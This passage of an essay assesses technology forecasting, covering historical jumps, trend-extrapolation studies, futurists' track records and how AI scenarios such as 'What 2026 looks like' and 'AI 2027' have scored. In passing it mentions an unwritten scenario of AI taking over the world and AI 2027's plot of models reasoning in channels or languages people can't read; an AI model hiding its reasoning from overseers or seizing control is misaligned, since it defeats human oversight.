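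The field has since moved to harder problems. DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022, and two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. By the 2024 contest, programs predicted the shapes of single protein units so well that the teams' results barely differed, but RNA molecules and the binding of antibodies to their targets remained difficult. AlphaFold 3, released the same year, also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. Tests in 2025 found that programs of this type did much worse on drug molecules and binding sites unlike those in their training data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of this weakness. These advances don't shorten clinical trials, so the effect on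 medicine has been slower than the scores would suggest.

### How much warning the rule allowed

The time between the last demonstration a scenario needed and the jump itself varies from about two years to more than seven:

| Jump | Demonstration that let an anchored scenario include it | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted powered flight, December 1903 | Langley's unmanned aircraft, May 1896 | 7.5 years |
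| Non-stop Atlantic flight, June 1919 | A 24-hour flight, July 1914 | 5 years |
| Atomic bomb, July 1945 | Neutrons from fission, March 1939 | 6 years |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | The first AlphaFold, December 2018 | 2 years |

Most of the six years between the discovery of fission and the bomb went on building things. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to make the weapon almost as soon as it seemed feasible, and about 90% of the project's money paid for factories and the uranium and plutonium they produced. Software doesn't need such factories. DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaFold 2 in under two weeks on 128 processor cores, so the two years it took to develop went on research. The computers needed for a new AI idea usually exist already, so two years is probably a better guide than six, and a sufficiently good idea could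 take less time.

To use these warnings, a writer also had to know which demonstrations mattered, which is much easier in hindsight. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the stars, and Rutherford's laboratory produced it in 1934. A writer in the 1930s who treated fusion the same way as fission would have been right about the hydrogen bomb of 1952 but wrong about fusion power stations, which nobody has yet got to supply a grid. Newspapers raised a false alarm based entirely on demonstrated technology in January 1933, when they reported that science was ready to harness the atom with accelerators, which were improving quickly.

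A more serious objection is that people remember these histories because they were surprising, so they can't show how often anchored scenarios miss jumps. Even AI Impacts' list, which favours jumps, includes many trends that had none. Famous surprises also leave out the jumps that everyone saw coming. Their absence probably shortens the typical warning in the table, though hindsight lengthens it by making each warning look clearer than it was.

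The objection has less force against comparisons within a single case, because those don't depend on how often jumps occur. Before 1939, writers following the rule would have missed the bomb because no known process could have produced one. Wells's looser method did better there, though it was off by 11 years and many other predictions made that way failed. The rule didn't cause Newcomb's mistake about flight. Everything the Wrights used was available to him, and he would have been wrong under any version of the rule. The Atlantic flight would have surprised only someone who followed progress in ships and ignored aircraft. Of the four jumps, only the bomb depended on a principle that nobody had recognised ten years earlier, and even then the rule would have allowed a scenario about a bomb before the United States spent serious money on building one.

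## How well trend extrapolation has predicted technology

Researchers judge how well a forecasting method works in general by scoring large collections of old forecasts, since four famous inventions can't show this. They also use hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasters still lack forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against. Past cost trends have been a fairly good guide to later costs. Predictions of particular inventions have been much less reliable, and hardly anyone has counted the inventions that forecasters missed.

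### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, against historical data. They used a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The percentage varies widely between technologies. Transistors, for example, got about 39% cheaper a year and American milk about 2%.

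Costs don't fall that evenly, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock every year:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, so an erratic technology has a high K. This model is a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the price one year, later falls start from the higher price. The traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and assumes costs return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short range.

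To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extend it from the latest cost. Two kinds of error grow as the forecast reaches τ years ahead. New shocks pile up, which adds K²τ to the variance. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together they give:

typical error in log cost = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

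"Typical" here means one standard deviation. A longer history reduces only the error from the drift, which becomes the larger of the two errors once the forecast period is longer than the history.

For their main test, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, starting from every possible year and looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. An extended formula that allows for this matched the errors well. Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes.

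### A forecast for solar panels

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, is then:

price = $0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

typical error = 0.15 × √(10 + 10²/33) = 0.54

An error of 0.54 in the logarithm is a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7, so the price should end up between $0.18 and $0.52 about two times in three. Allowing for correlated shocks raises the factor to 2.1 and widens the range to between $0.15 and $0.62. The same calculation works for other horizons:

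| Years ahead | Forecast price per watt | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 33 yearly changes | The same 33, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | $0.50 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 | $0.30 | 2.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 20 | $0.11 | 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.2-fold |

A writer in 2013 who followed the strict form of the no-vaporware rule would have kept the price at $0.82 in a scenario set in 2023, which is 2.7 times the trend forecast. If the random-walk model is right, $0.82 had only about a one-in-four chance of being closer, as a ratio, to the actual 2023 price than the trend forecast was.

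The model also gives a rough rate for jumps smaller than those AI Impacts counted. In a two-year jump, costs fall in one year by as much as they normally do in three. For solar modules, that requires a shock of −0.20, and the chance of a shock at least that large is about 9% a year. Solar prices were unusually erratic, though. Across all their technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves as fast as solar modules would then have a K of 0.096, and its chance of a two-year jump would be about 2% a year, or one in six over a decade. Some of these price drops have causes other than new techniques, such as a glut, so the rate of two-year technical jumps is probably lower.

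A jump of ten years' progress in solar prices would need a shock nearly seven times the typical size, which is practically impossible under the model. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of errors more extreme than the model predicts. They say that trends do sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting becomes hopeless. However, their data can't rule out rare jumps, because the 53 series add up to only about 1,000 years of records. At AI Impacts' average rate of 0.1% a year for jumps of more than a century's progress, 1,000 years of records would contain about one such jump on average, with a 37% chance of none.

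### Moore's law against Wright's law

An earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared how well six proposed laws of progress would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Moore's law predicts cost from time alone. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number produced doubles. Goddard's law uses yearly production instead, on the theory that progress comes from economies of scale. The other three combine these laws or add a delay.

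Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but gave such poor forecasts that they removed it from the main comparison. A good fit to past data, such as the one Ge and colleagues found for AI time horizons, is therefore weak evidence about the future.

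Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If the natural logarithm of total production rises by 0.30 a year while that of cost falls by 0.10, total production doubles every 2.3 years and each doubling cuts the cost by 21%. Both laws fit these numbers exactly, so the data can't show whether progress is driven by time, as in Moore's law, or by production, as in Wright's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly surged or stopped, because only Wright's law predicts that progress would speed up or stall with it.

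Even the better laws leave a lot of uncertainty. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A scenario could include either cheap or fairly expensive solar power in 2030 and stay within that range.

Trends in quantities seem less reliable than trends in costs. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. 2027 is now weeks away, and solar's share is far below 20%. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

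### How the data flatter smooth trends

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of each series couldn't have known which ones would keep improving. Technologies that never reached the market are also missing because they have no price history. Both omissions make trend extrapolation look more dependable than it would have been for someone choosing technologies in advance.

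Jumps are also hard to see in the data. Nagy and colleagues kept a series only if its unit stayed the same and it had at least ten years of data without a gap. A new technology that displaces an old one usually starts its own series. In such a database, ocean liners and aeroplanes would be separate series, and neither would show the 1919 jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test were included largely because data on them were available. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are computer hardware. All the series measure cost. AI Impacts found most of its jumps in features that are less closely tied to economic value than cost is. Smooth cost trends are therefore weak evidence that capabilities won't jump.

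### Predictions of particular devices

Many forecasts are about whether a device will exist by a certain date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine attributes of such forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 study for the American defence department by Carie Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 paper, also found that method and horizon mattered most, and warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events.

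Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Between 38% and 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable figure. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior American army scientists judged whether anyone, in any country, had built and tested each system, put it on sale or begun using it. The forecasts scored an average of 0.76 on a scale where 1 meant entirely true, with partial credit for those that were partly true.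 About 81% were at least half right. If a forecast also counts as correct when it only pointed to a promising line of research, the figure rises to 89%. Kott and Perconti repeated their conclusion for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), and put the accuracy at "76% or better".

Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti's rule gives full marks to a forecast for 2020 even if the device appeared in 2001, whereas Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, which may have raised the score. But they made the test harsher by deleting the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. Their list also includes two nearly opposite forecasts, one of which was bound to be right. One forecaster said that electromagnetic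 guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted one on a gunship.

Such studies rarely compare the forecasters with a simple baseline. Kott and Perconti describe an exception, a 30-year test of 18 predictions about mental health care. The forecasters expected nine developments to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

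Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical equipment. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communications, cyber and command systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data.

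### Predictions with no trend behind them

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Their book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank (according to the funder Coefficient Giving). In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score the list, and it judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant 90%, about 90 should have come true.

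About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that already existed in computing and communications in 1967. Kahn and Wiener could have extrapolated those trends.

Arb Research, a consultancy, carried out a wider test on the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction rated 4 was "above trend, or oddly detailed", and one rated 5 had no trend behind it. Leaving out ambiguous cases, the results were:

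| Author | All predictions | Predictions about what technology could do | Difficult predictions (rated 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 correct | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends whose location they didn't know, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

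Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study, reads these results favourably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose the three writers because they were famous for entertaining stories, not for accurate predictions. They put little effort into forecasting, yet Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, including many that weren't obvious. Karnofsky agrees that past futurists were overconfident, but says this doesn't mean they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He argues that forecasts about advanced AI would deserve attention even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

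That argument is sound for someone deciding what to prepare for, because a 50% chance of a serious event is enough to justify preparing. It is weaker evidence that the forecasters were skilled. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for a good score, and Arb's staff rated the difficulty of each prediction decades later, when they already knew the outcomes. Some correct predictions were also easy, such as Heinlein's that there would be no time travel.

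Extrapolation can fail as badly as free speculation if the forecaster is careless about the trend line. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, believes that technological progress keeps accelerating. According to Karnofsky's summary of two assessments, roughly as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, and among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil has claimed a success rate of 86% for his predictions, so the measured rate also depends on who judges them.

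In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, which can add little more once early deaths are rare. Kurzweil started with too high a rate, then assumed it would more than double. Someone using Farmer and Lafond's method would have estimated the rate from the data and given a range of error.

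### Early, late, false and missed

Trend forecasters have not tended to underestimate progress, as we would expect if sudden jumps often took them by surprise. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead, and at longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. Fye and colleagues looked at forecasts of when an event would happen and found that the predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. An article on Asimov in Scientific American concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine.

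False alarms are common among bold predictions. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to arrive by 2000. Of the 62 difficult predictions by the three novelists that Arb could settle, 37 were wrong, or about three for every two that came true. That ratio is far better than the one for the invented speculative scenarios described earlier, which produced 45 false alarms for six correct predictions of a jump. But the two ratios aren't quite comparable, because few of the novelists' correct predictions involved a sudden jump, and an "oddly detailed" prediction may need no new principle. Someone who had prepared only for true discontinuities would probably have seen a higher share of false alarms.

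The no-vaporware rule doesn't prevent false alarms either. *Futurism's Track Record* notes that even a technology with a successful prototype may not make commercial sense or become popular. A scenario writer therefore still has to judge whether anyone will pay for a device that has been shown to work.

The largest gap in this evidence is that a study that starts from a list of predictions can't find the technologies nobody predicted. *Technological predictions*, a review of forecasts from 1903 to 1970, notes that people imagined a television phone but did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or modern software. Scientific American likewise notes that Asimov did not foresee the internet. These examples were picked in hindsight, and the internet grew over decades, so the failure to predict it doesn't show that there was a sudden jump.

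Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes, since it could leave a country facing a "catastrophic surprise". They did not try to count such failures and recommend that others do so. A researcher could start with the weapons and sensors that armies had in 2020 and check which of them the forecasts of the 1990s had left out.

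## How anchored AI scenarios have scored

Few AI scenarios are old enough to score, and fewer contain enough dates and numbers to score fairly. The best-known exception is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact while he wrote 2023, and so on through 2026. He aimed for the most realistic course of events he could think of, though he expected the real world to depart from it quickly.

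The scenario mostly follows the scaling form of the no-vaporware rule. Its AI systems are successors to GPT-3. Companies train them on pictures and video as well as text, teach them to hold conversations, and combine them into "bureaucracies", in which one model hands work to another. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had started from the technology already available and asked what the obvious next step would be.

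| Year | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and sales repay them within about a year | Runs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | Models stop growing, enthusiasm fades and the chip shortage eases, while the US and China fight over chips | Some models grew, enthusiasm lasted and the shortage got worse. American export controls had begun in 2022 |
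| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and developers make models run longer before they answer | AI reached a high level at Diplomacy in 2022. Longer reasoning became standard |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and the internet splits into political territories | Assistants work and more than a billion people use AI, but the internet hasn't split that way |

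*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, using the scale that Arb Research applied to the science-fiction writers. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong, though the evaluation's own totals row has errors in two columns. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact percentages mean little. For 2025 and 2026, the fullest assessment is Collier's interview, in which Kokotajlo largely grades his own predictions.

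### Right about reasoning, wrong about games

The scenario's best prediction was about the largest change of method in the period. In the scenario's 2024, AI systems write notes to themselves in a "stream of consciousness", but they get distracted and drift into gibberish. In its 2025, the fashionable way to improve models is to run them for longer rather than make them bigger. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 appeared in September 2024, so Kokotajlo was late by a few months at most. He could include such models because he read the rule about existing technology loosely. He combined parts that already existed and assumed that the combination would eventually work.

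Kokotajlo was less accurate about the details. Like Leo Szilard with the nuclear chain reaction, he had the right principle but the wrong mechanism. In his scenario, useful agents come from training language models on games, first Diplomacy and then video games, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic about the business side. Processing the images in a video game is very expensive, and an assistant that plays Minecraft with its owner would bring in little extra money.

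Kokotajlo's clearest false alarm was about propaganda. In the scenario, companies and governments use AI to steer opinion so effectively that by 2026 most people keep to one of four ideological territories online, and Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong about this, but says nobody outside the platforms has good data. Limiting the scenario to existing technology did not prevent the mistake, because every technique involved already existed. He also expected companies to build chip factories much faster than they did. The 2025 evaluation also found his technical claims more accurate than his claims about society.

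The evaluation found that Kokotajlo's predictions about capability erred towards caution. This can happen without any sudden jump, as one of his assumptions shows. He assumed that by 2025, better methods would cut the computing power needed to train a given model to a tenth of what it was in 2020, an improvement of about 58% a year. He started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to a retrospective on her work, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed 30% a year when the true rate was 200%. Over five years, methods become 3.7 times better at 30% a year, ten times better at Kokotajlo's rate, and 243 times better at 200%. Both forecasters expected methods to improve but greatly underestimated how fast.

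The published scenario also stops before its most extreme events. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world, and that he left it out because he found the takeover difficult to write. He worried that readers who expected advanced AI to take another 20 years had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. The praise for *What 2026 looks like* therefore applies only to the years before the takeover. If he had included the 2027 draft, the scenario's largest prediction would still be untested.

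### The feedback loop in AI 2027

Kokotajlo used the same year-by-year method in *AI 2027* (2025), written with Lifland, Larsen and two other co-authors. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, benchmark scores and improvements in methods. After that, the scenario depends on the feedback form of the rule.

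AI 2027 uses a multiplier to show how much AI speeds up the improvement of methods at OpenBrain, an invented company. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its methods 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The multiplier reaches three in January 2027 and four in March, when OpenBrain's agents become better programmers than any human. Its authors call the part after 2026 much less certain and think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for agents to surpass all human programmers, but their median dates were later, and Eli Lifland's was 2030.

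Two breakthroughs in the scenario's March 2027 may or may not count as "demonstrated", depending on how loosely one reads the word. The first, which Marcus ridiculed, is a channel for dense internal signals. Researchers at Meta had published a version of it in 2024. The second is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers let a model use a lot of computing power on a problem, train a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo learned this way.

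Both ideas existed in 2025, but neither had produced the results the plot requires. AI 2027 says no leading company was known to use the dense channel in its main models, and guesses that the channel made training too inefficient. It assumes that better techniques, which it doesn't describe, will solve this by April 2027. It also lists substitutes that would work equally well in the story, such as models that learn to think in an artificial language people can't read. Because the plot needs only one of several routes to hidden reasoning, it is less fragile than Marcus implies by multiplying eight small chances.

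### From behind schedule to ahead of it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its own scenario, estimated that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, while its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, including that agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine.

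The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Computing power was mostly on schedule, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for time horizons also depends on the forecast used for comparison. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the graders' forecasting model but only 66% as fast as their published curve, which contained an error.

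In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, after leaving out older predictions that included the weak benchmark scores from mid-2025. It also called the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. There, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and moves much of the country's computing power to one site. The authors thought they would have heard if anything like this had happened.

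In August, research speed-up was among the measures furthest behind schedule. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged it five months ahead. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%.

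Some of this swing came from better information, because METR had seen internal data that the forecasters hadn't. If the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, it is probably still behind the scenario. But if the central estimate is about right, the 2025 scenario was closer to events than the more careful model its authors built afterwards. The scenario also included the right kind of change, a change of slope, which the feedback form of the rule allows.

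The authors' expected dates got later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still cited this forecast on 2 December in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

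A poor model can still produce a good date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* attacked the scenario's calculations, and a member of the AI 2027 team accepted some of its points. In July 2025, the team revised the model, which moved its median date a year and a half later. The revision may well have improved the mathematics, but the team's latest forecast is again close to the original date.

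### Marcus's own predictions

Marcus's 2025 criticism contained predictions that can be scored by the same standard. He gave a small chance that reliable agents would "truly advance AI research" by the end of that year. He was right, since the AI Futures Project found in its own grading that AI was helping a lot with coding by then but much less with the rest of research.

He also expected agents like those in the scenario to remain buggy demonstrations for years, which now looks wrong. The coding agent Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and METR's estimate implies that such tools were substantially speeding up research a year later.

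Marcus's most interesting argument was that every later event in AI 2027 depended on excellent research agents arriving by the end of 2025, so if they were late, everything after them would be late too. The agents were late, yet within a year the research speed-up had apparently overtaken the scenario's forecast. A late step delays the later ones only if they take as long as the scenario assumed, and here they seem to have gone faster. Marcus's main conclusion, that the scenario underestimates the time left "by years if not decades", can't be settled yet, but it looks weaker than it did when he wrote it.

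### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are a useful comparison because participants give numerical answers to fixed questions, and organisers publish the results whether or not they are flattering. In August 2021, the month Kokotajlo published his scenario, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the result was 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, expecting 57% when the result was about 68%. On a test of resistance to doctored images, progress was slower than they predicted.

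The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. When its organisers scored the short-range questions in 2025, they found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

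A newer contest attracted people who took rapid progress more seriously. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this survey, run by AI Digest. About half of the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered effects on the world, such as cyberattacks and company revenue. This time the participants overestimated progress on a leading benchmark and underestimated revenue.

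| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too low |
| Persuasion tournament: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) | It happened | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | About half the actual figure | About twice the forecast | Too low |
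| Lifland and colleagues' earlier model: at least a 1.7-fold research speed-up by November 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7-fold, from METR's estimate | Too low |

The errors lean towards underestimating AI, but not consistently enough that always predicting more would correct them. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for AI agents to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. For 2026, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's central estimate, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster who had learned from 2025 to expect less would therefore have done worse in 2026.

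One forecaster tried to catch both overestimates and underestimates of AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five fields. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. One of the easier tasks was to play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, with little help. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, in about 112,000 steps.

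The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has a longer record. Its editors have graded 69 of their forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% fully right, compared with 54% for the first three years of *What 2026 looks like*. The questions differ in difficulty, so the gap is weak evidence about skill, but Kokotajlo was forecasting up to three years ahead and his forecasts had to fit together in one story.

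### Predictions of a plateau or a new paradigm

Dated predictions by people who expect today's methods to stall or be replaced are hard to find. Ge and colleagues' forecast of a plateau after July 2026 already looks wrong. *My AI predictions for 2027* predicts that people will broadly acknowledge a plateau in large language models and discuss what kind of AI must replace them. That prediction still has a year to run, but at the end of 2026, a person who disagreed with it seems more likely to be proved right.

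In 2025, a forum user called Testingthewaters, who believed in a new paradigm, made a more exact prediction. The user expected research on online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as it reads, to produce a small model within six months that was as good as GPT-4 and had practically no limit on how much it could take in. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. The no-vaporware rule is meant to prevent false alarms like this one, although one case can't show how common they are.

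People optimistic about existing methods have also raised false alarms. The same collection includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it reports is 37.2%. Overestimating the rate of progress can cause such an error even when a forecast assumes no undemonstrated technique.

None of these cases is a jump that a speculative scenario foresaw and an anchored one missed. Such jumps may be rare, or none may have happened to fall in a five-year period when known methods kept improving. The scores show that anchored scenarios can keep up with fast progress from known methods, but they provide little evidence about how the same writers would handle an advance from a technique that nobody had demonstrated.

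### Two famous scenarios with the same lead author

This evidence comes mostly from two scenarios that Kokotajlo led, so they aren't independent tests of the rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in the same style, extended trends in computing power and methods to predict human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. The scorecard is weak evidence because it is one person's grading of eight predictions.

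*What 2026 looks like* is also famous partly because it did well. Suppose 20 people had each written a scenario in 2021, each with a 10% chance of doing as well by luck. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%, and people today would be discussing that one. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on such stories and encouraged others to write their own. He also challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. The challenge was fair, but people whose scenarios had done worse had little reason to answer it.

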